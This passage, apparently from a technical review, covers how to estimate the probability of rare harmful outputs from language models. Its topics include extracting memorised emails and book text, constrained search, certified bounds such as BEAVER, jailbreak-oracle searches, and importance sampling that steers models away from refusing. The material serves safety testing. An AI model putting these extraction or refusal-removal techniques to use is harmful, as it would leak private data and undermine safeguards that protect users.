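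Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 emails in the Enron dataset from Pythia 2.8B, while top-k sampling could extract up to 9.04% with enough attempts. But greedy decoding can also exaggerate what an ordinary user would see. If a passage counts as extractable only when it is 99.9% certain to appear, sampling needed about 169 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling, whatever the number of attempts.

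In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 200 books and 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as extracted if the model's probability of completing it word for word was at least 1 in 1,000. Measuring 27,000 probabilities of that size to within 10% by sampling would take about 2.7 billion responses.

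The table shows how much of two books lies within passages above three higher thresholds.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

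Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984*, but its extraction rate on random passages from the collection that contained these books was only about 0.6%.

### Is a high probability evidence of memorisation?

A model can also assign a high probability to text that was not in its training data, if the text is predictable. The study of books therefore included controls, such as books published after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in these books came near the threshold. With the longer prompts, only one passage in about 62,000 from one of the books had a probability of even 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is too small to measure by sampling.

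Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned such controls into a formal test. The tester scores $N$ passages that the model cannot have seen but that otherwise resemble the passage in question, in source, format and length for example. If $c$ of them score at least as high as that passage, the p-value is

$$\frac{1+c}{N+1}$$

A small p-value means that predictability alone would rarely produce such a high score. If an unseen passage is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, a tester who claims memorisation whenever the p-value is at most 1% will wrongly flag at most 1% of unseen passages. With $N$ controls, the test can't support a false-positive rate below $1/(N+1)$, so a strict standard needs many controls.

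Short strings are especially easy to mistake for memorised ones. When OLMo 2 32B continued Wikipedia passages for 10 tokens, it reproduced unseen text about 24% as often as training text. A tester who counted every match as memorisation would have included many that the model could produce without having memorised the text.

For 50-token passages from books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. A probability of $10^{-20}$ can therefore be good evidence that the model memorised a passage, even though users will almost certainly never see the model write it under that prompt. Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable" for memorised text that is also nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

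### Counting near-copies

A failure is rarely limited to one exact string. A copied page with one comma changed is still a copy, but teacher forcing on the original does not count the probability of the changed version. The tester could in principle score every variant and add up the probabilities, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than $10^{12}$ variants that differ from it in at most two tokens.

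Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, search for probable near-copies of the original text. Their method keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each by its 40 most probable next tokens, and again keeps the 20 most probable. At the last token it keeps all 800 candidates. The tester then adds up the probabilities of those that differ from the original by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of a near-copy, because the search may have dropped other near-copies.

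This works well for memorised text because the probability is concentrated in a few continuations. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would bring a continuation's probability below 1 in 1,000. A 50-token continuation above that level can therefore contain at most nine of them, which makes the search likely to keep it.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of writing a near-copy. With the larger Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the book fell below the 1-in-1,000 threshold for an exact copy but passed it when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero under the top-k cutoff. In one case, the model put a space after a dash where the original had none, and that version alone had a probability of 77.7%.

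The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a near-copy probability of 1 in 1,000 by sampling takes about 100,000 samples. In a test on another passage, whose near-copies had a total probability of about 1%, the search found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, while 20 samples included no near-copies.

### From a pattern to a search

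Near-copies are one kind of set, defined by their distance from a known text. ReLM, the system Kuchnik and colleagues used to rank possible birth dates for George Washington, accepts any set that a regular expression can describe. A regular expression is a compact notation for a pattern of text. For example, `The ((cat)|(dog))` stands for "The cat" and "The dog", and `[0-9]{4}` stands for any four digits.

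ReLM first converts the expression into an automaton, a graph of states joined by arrows, with one character on each arrow. Every path from the start to an end state spells one string in the set. The path for "The" has three arrows, labelled T, h and e.

Language models process text as tokens, so ReLM next converts the character graph into a token graph. For every state and every token in the vocabulary, it checks whether the token's characters spell a path from that state. If they do, it adds a shortcut arrow from the start of the path to its end. The graph for "The" gains shortcuts for "Th", "he" and "The", because GPT-2 has a token for each.

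Finally, ReLM moves through the token graph and asks the model for probabilities as it goes. It can do this in two ways.

The first is a shortest-path search. ReLM gives each arrow a length of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. Adding lengths is then equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the most probable token sequence in the set. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm returns the sequences from most to least probable, without repeats. If the decoding rule has a top-k cutoff, ReLM drops every path that uses a token outside the top k, along with all continuations of that path.

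The second is random sampling, for when the tester wants a distribution and not a ranked list. ReLM lets the prompt itself be a pattern, and the tester may want every prompt in it to be equally likely. Choosing arrows at random does not achieve this. Suppose the possible prompts are "a", "b", "bb" and "bbb". Two arrows leave the start, so an equal choice between them would pick "a" half the time, although it is only one prompt in four. ReLM instead weights each arrow by the number of complete strings that can follow it:

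$$P(\text{arrow}) = \frac{\text{strings through this arrow}}{\text{strings through all arrows from the same state}}$$

Here "a" gets a weight of 1/4 and the arrow to the other three gets 3/4. When Kuchnik and colleagues allowed one-character typing errors in a prompt, equal weights put 80% of the errors in the first six characters, while the corrected weights spread them evenly over about 20 characters. The weights apply only to the prompt, and the model's probabilities determine what follows it.

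### One string, many encodings

The word "The" has four encodings in GPT-2: one token, T followed by he, Th followed by e, or three single letters. The number of encodings can double with each added character. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Llama 2's vocabulary allows more than $10^{267}$ encodings of the paper's abstract.

The software that prepares training text always uses the same encoding for a given string, called the canonical encoding. This is often but not always the shortest encoding. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Thinging", whose canonical encoding in GPT-2 has three tokens, although two would be enough.

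Ordinary training never includes non-canonical encodings, but models still give them some probability. Kuchnik and colleagues found them in about 3% of unprompted samples from GPT-2 and 2% of those from GPT-2 XL. A reader would not notice, because they decode to the same characters as the canonical encoding.

The true probability of a string $s$ is the sum over all its encodings:

$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_{t \,:\, \text{text}(t) = s} P(t \mid x)$$

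Teacher forcing on the canonical encoding measures one term of this sum exactly, so it gives a lower bound on the string's probability. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the full sum is #P-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

The canonical encoding usually accounts for almost all of a text's probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the sum over all encodings and found that including the non-canonical ones changed the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases. For the passage with a probability of 1.4 in 100,000, a 0.5% change in the log-likelihood would raise the probability by about 6%.

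Long or unusual words can be exceptions. In Geh and colleagues' example, "Hypnopaturist", the canonical encoding had only 0.04% of the total probability and another had 99.48%. A tester who scored only the canonical encoding would underestimate the word's probability by a factor of 2,500. They also found that non-canonical encodings became more common as samples grew longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

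### ReLM's experiments on GPT-2

Kuchnik and colleagues tested ReLM on GPT-2 models, which were already old, but the experiments are still useful as a comparison between searching a set and sampling.

In the first experiment, they looked for web addresses that GPT-2 XL had memorised. They gave the model the usual opening of an address, then either used ReLM to search for the most probable completions or sampled 10,000 completions at each of several maximum lengths. They counted an address as valid if the website responded successfully. ReLM found new valid addresses 15 times as fast as the best sampling set-up. Much of the sampling was wasted on duplicates, which made up over 90% of the results at short lengths and 25% at the longest.

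However, a working address is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can guess the address of a popular site, and the experiment had no controls for such guesses. Some of the addresses ReLM found may also have been near-duplicates. In Adamson and Song's replication, the first three results were Pinterest's home page, the same address with a slash at the end, and a page on the same site.

In the second experiment, Kuchnik and colleagues searched a large text file for six insulting words and found 2,807 passages. They gave GPT-2 XL the text before each insult and checked whether the insult was a possible continuation under top-k sampling with $k = 40$. ReLM also accepted non-canonical encodings and one-character changes. It succeeded on 91% of the prompts it processed in five hours, compared with 37% for the standard method on the full set. The paper's claim of 2.5 times as many extractions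 comes from these two rates. On the prompts ReLM processed, the standard method succeeded on only 27%.

These percentages measure how often an insult was possible, so they are a poor guide to how often GPT-2 would write one. A continuation with a probability of one in a billion would count as much as one with a probability of one half. Some successes were also false positives, because changing one letter can turn an insult into a harmless word such as "witch".

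The third experiment tested for gender bias. ReLM drew 5,000 sentences about men and 5,000 about women, of the form "The man was trained in" followed by one of ten fields. With canonical encodings and a fixed prompt, GPT-2 XL associated women more with medicine, social sciences and art, and men more with computer science, information systems and engineering. When ReLM allowed every encoding and the model generated the whole sentence, most of the sentences ended in "art" for both genders. The p-value for a difference between the genders rose from $10^{-229}$ to $10^{-18}$. Both values are overwhelming evidence of some difference, but they don't measure its size.

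Kuchnik and colleagues traced the change to a non-canonical encoding of "trained" that ReLM sampled ten times as often as the canonical one. After this encoding, the model favoured words that share letters with "art", such as "artificial".

Restricted sampling can by itself distort the relative probabilities of the allowed outputs. Suppose a sampler allows only the answers "art" and "science". The model gives the token "art" a probability of 0.02, but nine times out of ten it would continue into a longer word, so the complete answer "art" has a probability of 0.002. "Science" has a probability of 0.01 and always ends there, so the model is five times as likely to answer "science". A sampler that only blocks forbidden tokens at each step selects the first token using the probabilities 0.02 and 0.01, then blocks any continuation of "art", so it returns "art" two-thirds of the time.

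Vieira and colleagues describe the same difficulty for samplers restricted to canonical encodings. Correct sampling requires summing the probabilities of all permitted completions, which is too much to compute, so practical samplers approximate it one step at a time. If the set is small, a tester can avoid the problem by scoring every complete answer, including the token that ends it.

### The replication

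Adamson and Song repeated the web-address and gender-bias experiments in 2025, along with a test in which GPT-2 had to guess the last word of a passage. They did not repeat the search for insults.

For web addresses, they found a speed advantage of about 10 times instead of 15. They attribute the difference to their smaller sample of 1,000 completions. They also counted redirected addresses as valid, which the original had not done, and used different hardware, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable.

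The last-word test used ReLM to rule out unsuitable answers step by step. The table shows the accuracy of the small GPT-2 model.

| Permitted answers | Original, about 500 passages | Replication, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Any word | 27% | 35% |
| Words from the passage | 43% | 45% |
| The same, if the text ends there | 46% | 43% |
| The same, without common words such as "it" | 52% | 48% |

The restrictions helped in both cases, but the total gain fell from 25 percentage points to 13. With only 100 passages, each accuracy figure in the replication has a standard error of about 5 points, so the small drop in the third row could be sampling error.

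The replication again found that GPT-2 associated women with medicine and men with computer science, and that using a fixed prompt changed the strength of these associations. This supports the main findings, but the replication used the same family of models, so it doesn't show how well ReLM would work on current ones.

### Failures without a pattern

Kuchnik and colleagues chose explicit insults partly because a regular expression can describe them. Most harmful output can't be specified this way, because dangerous instructions can take countless forms.

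If every string in a set $S$ is a failure, the set's total probability is a lower bound on the failure probability:

$$p(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x)$$

The bound can be close to the true probability for a password but almost useless for a long harmful answer. Suppose a model could give the same dangerous advice in $10^{20}$ different wordings, each with a probability of $10^{-23}$. It would give the advice once in 1,000 responses, but a tester who scored a million of the wordings would measure a total probability of only $10^{-17}$. Hayes and colleagues suggest applying their method to harmful target strings, which would work best for short strings with few variants.

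Beam search doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on a few continuations having most of the probability. A method for bounding the total probability of failing responses would have to account for the continuations the search didn't explore.

### Access to the model

All these methods need the model's probabilities for text that the tester chooses, which open-weight models provide. The commercial options described earlier are not enough, even where they still work. A list of the 20 most probable tokens does not give the exact probability of the token ranked 21st, and a tester who cannot force the model's opening words sees only the probabilities along the output it happened to generate.

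With a reasoning model, a single pass gives the probability of an answer after only one of many possible chains of reasoning. The tester can sample many chains, compute the answer's exact probability after each, and take the average. This is usually more precise than counting how often the answer appears, but it will still miss a failure that depends on a rare chain of reasoning.

### How often would the model enter the set?

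A restricted query, like a forced opening, gives only a conditional figure: which member of the set the model prefers, not how often it would produce any of them. Let $Z$ be the total probability of the set. The probability of a string within the set is then

$$P(y \mid x, S) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Z}$$

Suppose a model that can write only an insult or a compliment chooses the insult 70% of the time. If, without that restriction, it writes either one only once in a million responses, the insult appears in 0.7 responses per million. The gender-bias experiment is limited in this way because it compares ten fields but does not show how often GPT-2 would mention any of them.

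The tester can often recover $Z$, or at least a lower bound on it, by adding up the original probabilities of the complete strings in the set. ReLM's shortest-path search provides these probabilities. A sampler that rescales the probabilities at every step provides them only if it also records how much probability it removed. If the set is rare, estimating $Z$ by naive sampling runs into the original problem that few or no samples may land in the set.

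Even an exact $Z$ applies to only one prompt. In the study of books, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 12.5% of *Beloved* when tested with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% when tested with 800-token prompts. Cooper and colleagues calculated each underlying probability without sampling error, but the result still depended on which prompts they chose. Few users would give a model 800 tokens of a novel to continue.

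## Can the probability of a bad output be bounded without sampling?

A tester who can read a model's probabilities can bound a prompt's failure probability without sampling any responses. BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues, released December 2025, revised November 2026) explores the tree of continuations, adds up the probability of the responses it has checked, and counts everything it has not reached as possibly bad.

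At the start, all the probability is unresolved. At each step, BEAVER picks the unresolved node with the most probability. If that node is an unfinished text, BEAVER runs one forward pass of the model to get the probability of each next token, then divides the node's probability among the texts that are one token longer. If the node is a complete response, the judge decides whether it is a failure. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical prompt with very short answers, where "No" is safe and "Yes" is a failure.

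| Step | Most probable unresolved node | Result | Safe | Bad | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty text (1.00) | Splits into "No" 0.70, "Yes" 0.25, "Maybe" 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Unfinished "No" (0.70) | Always ends there | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Complete "No" (0.70) | Judged safe | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Unfinished "Yes" (0.25) | Ends there 0.20, or goes on to "Yes, but" 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
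| 5 | Complete "Yes" (0.20) | Judged a failure | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

After five steps, 0.7 of the probability is safe, 0.2 is bad and 0.1 is unopened. The failure probability is therefore between 0.2, if none of the unopened probability leads to failures, and 0.3, if all of it does. This took three forward passes and two decisions by the judge.

### Why the bounds hold

Let $B$ be the total probability of the responses judged to be failures, and $U$ the unresolved probability. Then at every step

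$$B \;\le\; p(x) \;\le\; B + U$$

Every possible response has either been judged or falls under exactly one unresolved node. The probability of an unfinished text equals the total probability of the complete responses that begin with it, as long as generation always ends, which a length limit guarantees. The probability of a bad output therefore lies between $B$ and $B + U$. Opening a node only divides its probability, and judging a response only moves probability out of $U$, so this interval never gets wider. A tester can stop at any time and still have valid bounds. Unlike a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which can miss the true value up to 5% of the time, these bounds always contain it if the judge's verdicts are correct.

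Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that starts from the empty text and opens one node per forward pass can finish in fewer passes than BEAVER. The tester sets a tolerance, such as 0.001, and the search stops when no unresolved node has a probability above it. Any such method must therefore open every unfinished text whose probability is above the tolerance. BEAVER opens only those texts, because it always takes the most probable node next and a longer text is never more probable than the text it extends.

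This keeps the largest unresolved node as small as possible, but many small nodes can add up to a lot of probability. In the paper's example, a model writes shell commands and fails if it uses a forbidden one. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search stops after eight forward passes. The unresolved nodes each have a probability of at most 0.06, but their total is 0.33, so the failure probability is between 0.09 and 0.42.

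Judging unfinished text can narrow the interval. Once a forbidden command appears, the response is a failure however it continues, so BEAVER can count the whole branch as bad immediately. In the example, this raises the lower bound from 0.09 to 0.17 and avoids three of the eight forward passes. BEAVER can't count a branch as good after a harmless opening, because the response can still turn bad later.

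### Tests on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks with 300 prompts each. In the privacy task, a response fails if it contains a real email address from the Enron dataset. In the code task, it fails if a pattern-matching tool finds an insecure line of C or C++. In the toxicity task, it fails if a classifier gives it a toxicity score of at least 0.5 at any point. The prompts contained instructions that pushed a model towards failing, so the results don't describe ordinary use.

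A prompt counted as risky if the lower bound on its failure probability was above 10%, safe if the upper bound was below 10%, and open otherwise. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Task | Maximum response length | Forward passes per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 19 | 3.5 seconds |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 1,139 | 133 seconds |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 538 | 123 seconds |

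The two-minute times are for 32 prompts running at once, so a full run of 300 prompts averaged less than five seconds per prompt.

The researchers compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws complete responses, judges them, and adds the exact probability of each distinct response to the safe or bad total. The sampling verifier's bounds are as valid as BEAVER's but usually wider.

BEAVER certified more prompts as risky than the sampling verifier did, by a factor of up to 7.6 according to the paper's abstract, but the advantage varied greatly between tasks. In the privacy task, their counts differed by at most one prompt, though the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many forward passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER certified 97 code prompts as risky and the sampling verifier 95, while the counts for toxicity prompts were 93 and 4. That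 last ratio is far above 7.6, which may be an average over models.

The number of risky prompts also depends on the judge. In an earlier test on 318 toxicity prompts, raising the failure threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

### Would naive sampling have done as well?

Naive sampling easily detects a failure probability above 10%, but the experiments did not include it as a baseline. The sampling verifier does badly on toxicity because, for each sample, it counts only the probability of that exact text. If a model writes a different toxic sentence every time, the total probability confirmed as bad stays tiny even when most samples are toxic.

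On the first 50 toxicity prompts, BEAVER proved that Gemma-3-12B fails at least 70% of the time on average. The sampling verifier used about 2,150 forward passes per prompt and confirmed only about 4%. The same number of passes could generate at least 67 responses of 32 tokens, and counting the failures among them would have identified a risky prompt. If the model fails on a prompt 70% of the time, about 47 of the 67 responses would be failures, and the Clopper-Pearson interval would run from roughly 58% to 81%.

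Naive sampling can also show, with 95% confidence, that a prompt's probability of a bad output is below the 10% threshold. By the formula for clean tests, this takes 29 responses without a failure, or at most 928 forward passes. BEAVER used an average of 560 passes on Qwen3-4B's toxicity prompts and left 104 of the 300 undecided. At this threshold, BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds are certain, whereas a tester who applies a 95% rule to hundreds of prompts should expect some mistakes.

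BEAVER removes the need to sample responses, but the prompts are still a sample. It certified 54 of the 300 toxicity prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B, which gives a 95% interval of 13.8% to 22.8% for the share of the whole prompt population that it would certify as risky. The share that is actually risky could be higher, because BEAVER left some prompts undecided. If all of those were risky too, the share in the sample would be 53%.

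### Long responses

For Qwen3-4B on toxicity prompts, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe output averaged 0.684 and 0.908, so the average probability of failure is between 9.2% and 31.6%.

Lowering the tolerance helps only slowly. The table comes from a longer run on the same model and task.

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Unresolved probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 26.8% |
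| 0.001 | 561 | 22.4% |
| 0.0001 | 4,068 | 17.8% |

Each tenfold reduction in tolerance took about seven times as many forward passes and resolved about 4.5 more percentage points. If that trend continued for three more reductions, about 4 points would still be unresolved after 1.4 million forward passes per prompt. With naive sampling, the same number of passes could produce more than 43,000 responses, and if none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.007%.

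The reason is the shape of the tree, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes by a branching factor $B$, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A balanced tree with branching factor $B$ and a depth of $N$ tokens has $B^N$ complete responses. With a branching factor of only 1.5, there are about 430,000 equally likely responses of 32 tokens, each with a probability of about 2 in a million. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop 18 tokens in, before reaching a complete response. Unless the judge could already classify some of the unfinished texts as failures, the failure probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. At 500 tokens, there are about $10^{88}$ possible responses.

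Naive sampling avoids this problem because its precision depends on how many responses the tester draws, not on how many the model could write. A thousand samples give a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points.

Refusals are hard to certify for the same reason, because a model can phrase them in many ways. In a separate test of reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten toxicity prompts and computed bounds on the answer after each chain. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 301 chains ended with a decision to refuse. Of the answers that followed these chains, BEAVER could certify only one as safe and certified nine as risky. Most of the others may well have been harmless, but their probability was spread over too many wordings. Each bound also applies only to the chain it was computed for. For another model, seven of the ten prompts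 were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a tester still has to sample the reasoning.

Discarding improbable tokens makes the search manageable, but an upper bound must still account for their probability. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) notes that after a top-k cutoff, the tester doesn't know how much probability the remaining tree contains. BEAVER tracks the total probability it discards and counts it as unresolved. This total averaged 1.8% on toxicity and 2.4% on code, so with these settings the upper bound on the failure probability typically could not fall below about 2%. Cooper and colleagues had a similar problem when searching for near-copies of memorised text, where the upper bound was "often too loose to be useful".

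However, if the deployed product uses a cutoff or a low temperature, the tester can apply the same rule to the tree and has less to search. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-4B's toxicity prompts, with the main run repeated in the first row.

| Decoding rule | Risky | Safe | Open | Unresolved probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 52 | 144 | 104 | 22.4% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 44 | 203 | 53 | 7.0% |
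| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 45 | 234 | 21 | 3.6% |
| Greedy | 31 | 269 | 0 | 0% |

Greedy decoding gives only one response per prompt, so checking that response is enough to tell whether the prompt fails under greedy decoding. But at least 21 prompts that passed this way had a failure probability above 10% under plain sampling.

### Finding a failure is easier than ruling one out

A lower bound requires much less work than an upper bound, which has to account for every possible response. The total probability of any set of failing responses is a lower bound, so the tester can search wherever failures seem likely and ignore the rest of the tree.

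Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute only a lower bound this way. Their search uses the model's internal activations to estimate which branches lead to harm. A wrong estimate wastes computation but cannot invalidate the bound, because the search counts only the failures it has found, at their exact probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) similarly keeps selected paths at their original probabilities and assigns all the remaining probability to a separate state, so the total for the selected paths is a valid lower bound.

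Nazeri and colleagues tested four harmful requests at several temperatures, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per test. Naive sampling found no failures, while the search found some in nearly every setting. The nonzero lower bounds on the failure probability ranged from about $10^{-34}$ to 1.3 in a million. The Clopper-Pearson upper bounds for the same settings, calculated from the few responses that fit in the budget, were between about 4% and 28%. In one case, the failure probability could be anywhere between $3 \times 10^{-14}$ and 28%.

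More sampling would lower the upper bounds, but the smallest lower bounds have little practical meaning. If a product received the same request ten million times a day, a failure with a probability of $10^{-34}$ would take about $10^{27}$ days to appear on average. Such a bound proves that the model can produce the failure, but a model can produce almost any text when the decoding rule has no cutoff. A lower bound of one in a million is more useful, because a busy service could produce the failure within a day.

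Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, the reimplemented method certified 6 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. The method could not certify any prompt as safe, because it gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure. But the 10% threshold favours BEAVER, which searches the most probable text first. If a model nearly always refuses, the most probable text consists of refusals, and BEAVER would usually stop before reaching a one-in-a-million failure, which a guided search has a better chance of finding.

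In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) define the jailbreak oracle problem as deciding whether a model can produce a harmful response whose own probability is above a given threshold. If a search finds such a response, the answer is yes, provided the judge was right to label it harmful. If the search runs out of time first, the answer remains unknown.

Lin and colleagues' system spent up to ten minutes on each of 128 harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, it found a harmful response to 24.2% of them, compared with 11.7% for naive sampling that processed the same number of tokens. It timed out on another 69.5%, so the search finished without finding a harmful response on only about eight prompts. Across the models, between 41% and 70% of prompts timed out. They therefore describe the system as a tool for finding counterexamples rather than for proving safety.

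Even a finished search would not bound the failure probability, because it considers the probability of each response separately. In the earlier example, dangerous advice has $10^{20}$ possible wordings, each with a probability of $10^{-23}$. A search with a threshold of $10^{-20}$ could correctly find no dangerous response above that threshold, although the model gives the advice once in 1,000 responses.

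The threshold is also easy to misread, because Lin and colleagues set it to 1 in 10,000 but multiply that figure by the average probability of a text of the same length. They describe it as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. But if a typical 50-token text has a probability of $10^{-12}$, the actual threshold is $10^{-16}$, and a single response at that level would appear once in ten quadrillion generations.

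Like ReLM, these searches work on open-weight models but not on most commercial APIs. A list of the 20 most probable tokens might often be enough for BEAVER, since opening a node added an average of 4.5 new nodes on code and 6.4 on toxicity, and the tester could count the rest as unresolved. The bigger obstacle is that the tester must make the model continue from thousands of different unfinished responses, which is impossible if the API doesn't let the tester write the start of a response. The method of Nazeri and colleagues also needs the model's internal activations, which these APIs do not provide.

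## Can rare outputs be made common and then weighted back?

A tester who has a model's weights can alter the model so that it fails often, sample responses from the altered version, and correct for the alteration by computing each response's probability under both versions. This method is called importance sampling, and the altered version is called the proposal model.

Let $P$ be the original model under the product's decoding rule and $Q$ the proposal model. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by $Q(y \mid x)$ changes nothing:

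$$p(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,J(x,y) = \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\,J(x,y)$$

The second sum is an average over responses drawn from $Q$. The tester therefore draws $n$ responses from the proposal model, gives each one the weight $w_i = P(y_i \mid x)/Q(y_i \mid x)$, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,J(x,y_i)$$

This estimate is correct on average if the proposal model can produce every failure that the original can.

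In an idealised case, the original model fails with probability 0.0001, the proposal model fails with probability 0.5, and every failing response is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal model. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0002. Among 500 samples, about 250 fail, and the estimate has a standard error of about 4.5% of its value. With 500 naive samples, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing any failure, and would need about 5 million samples to match that precision.

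Forcing an opening is a crude form of importance sampling. In the hypothetical harmful request, a proposal model that always opens with "Sure" gives each response a weight of 0.001. 80% of these responses fail, so the estimate is 0.0008. The true failure probability is 0.0012, because some responses that open with "Here" also fail, and this proposal model never produces them. If it opened with each word half the time, the weights would be 0.002 for "Sure" and 0.008 for "Here", and the estimate would average 0.0012.

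### Unequal weights

The ideal proposal model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original does. Every failure would then have the same weight, $p(x)$, so one sample would give the exact answer. Building this model requires already knowing $p(x)$, so testers have to use an approximation.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two ways in which an approximation adds error. Let $r$ be the proposal model's failure rate, and let $D$ be the variance of the weights among its failures, divided by the square of their mean. The squared relative error is

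$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right]$$

The idealised case has $r = 0.5$ and $D = 0$, which gives 1/500. If $D$ were 100, the standard error would rise from 4.5% to 63%, even though half the samples would still be failures. Changing the model more tends to raise both $r$ and $D$, so the proposal model that fails most often is usually not the best one.

Long responses make the weights more unequal, because the weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. For responses of 100 tokens, 250 failures are then worth about 92 equally weighted ones. At 400 tokens they are worth about 5, and at 1,000 tokens it takes about 22,000 failures to match one equally weighted failure.

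### Steering a model towards failure

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which reported the 10,000-sample results, is mainly about building better proposal models. Its method starts with activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

For harmful requests, the researchers recorded these activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The difference between the average activations on the two sets gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activations along that direction makes the model refuse less without any training, and the tester can choose how much to remove.

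The steered model may write very differently from the original, so the method has two ways to bring the proposal model closer to the original. Mixing uses a weighted average of the steered and original probabilities at each token. Switching has the steered model write the first few tokens and the original write the rest. After the switch, the proposal model is the same as the original, so the remaining ratios are all 1. In the example with a 10% difference per token, switching after 20 tokens would make 250 failures worth about 205, however long the response. Switching suits refusals because the opening often determines whether the model complies.

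The tester still has to choose the strength of the steering, the mixing proportion and the switching point. The researchers used the cross-entropy method. They drew responses using randomly chosen settings, gave each failure its importance weight, and selected the settings $\phi$ that maximised

$$\sum_i w_i\,J(x,y_i)\,\log Q_\phi(y_i \mid x)$$

This favours a proposal model that would often produce the failures found so far, especially those most probable under the original model. The researchers ran the search on 10% of the requests and used the settings it selected for all of them. On each of the five models, these settings gave a smaller error than the fixed steering strengths they compared them with.

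The paper reports that importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 naive samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000.

The researchers also tested sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and hallucination, meaning made-up facts. For each trait, they put 20 leading questions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One question asked the model to agree that nine-to-five working is outdated, and another asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. The steering vectors came from comparing responses that showed the trait with responses that did not. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait in these tests.

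A 10- to 20-fold saving is far below the 10,000-fold saving in the idealised case, partly because many of the requests fail more often than once in 10,000. If the original model fails 1% of the time, even a perfect alteration that raises the failure rate to 50% saves only a factor of 99. The rest of the gap comes from unequal weights and from proposal models that fail less than half the time.

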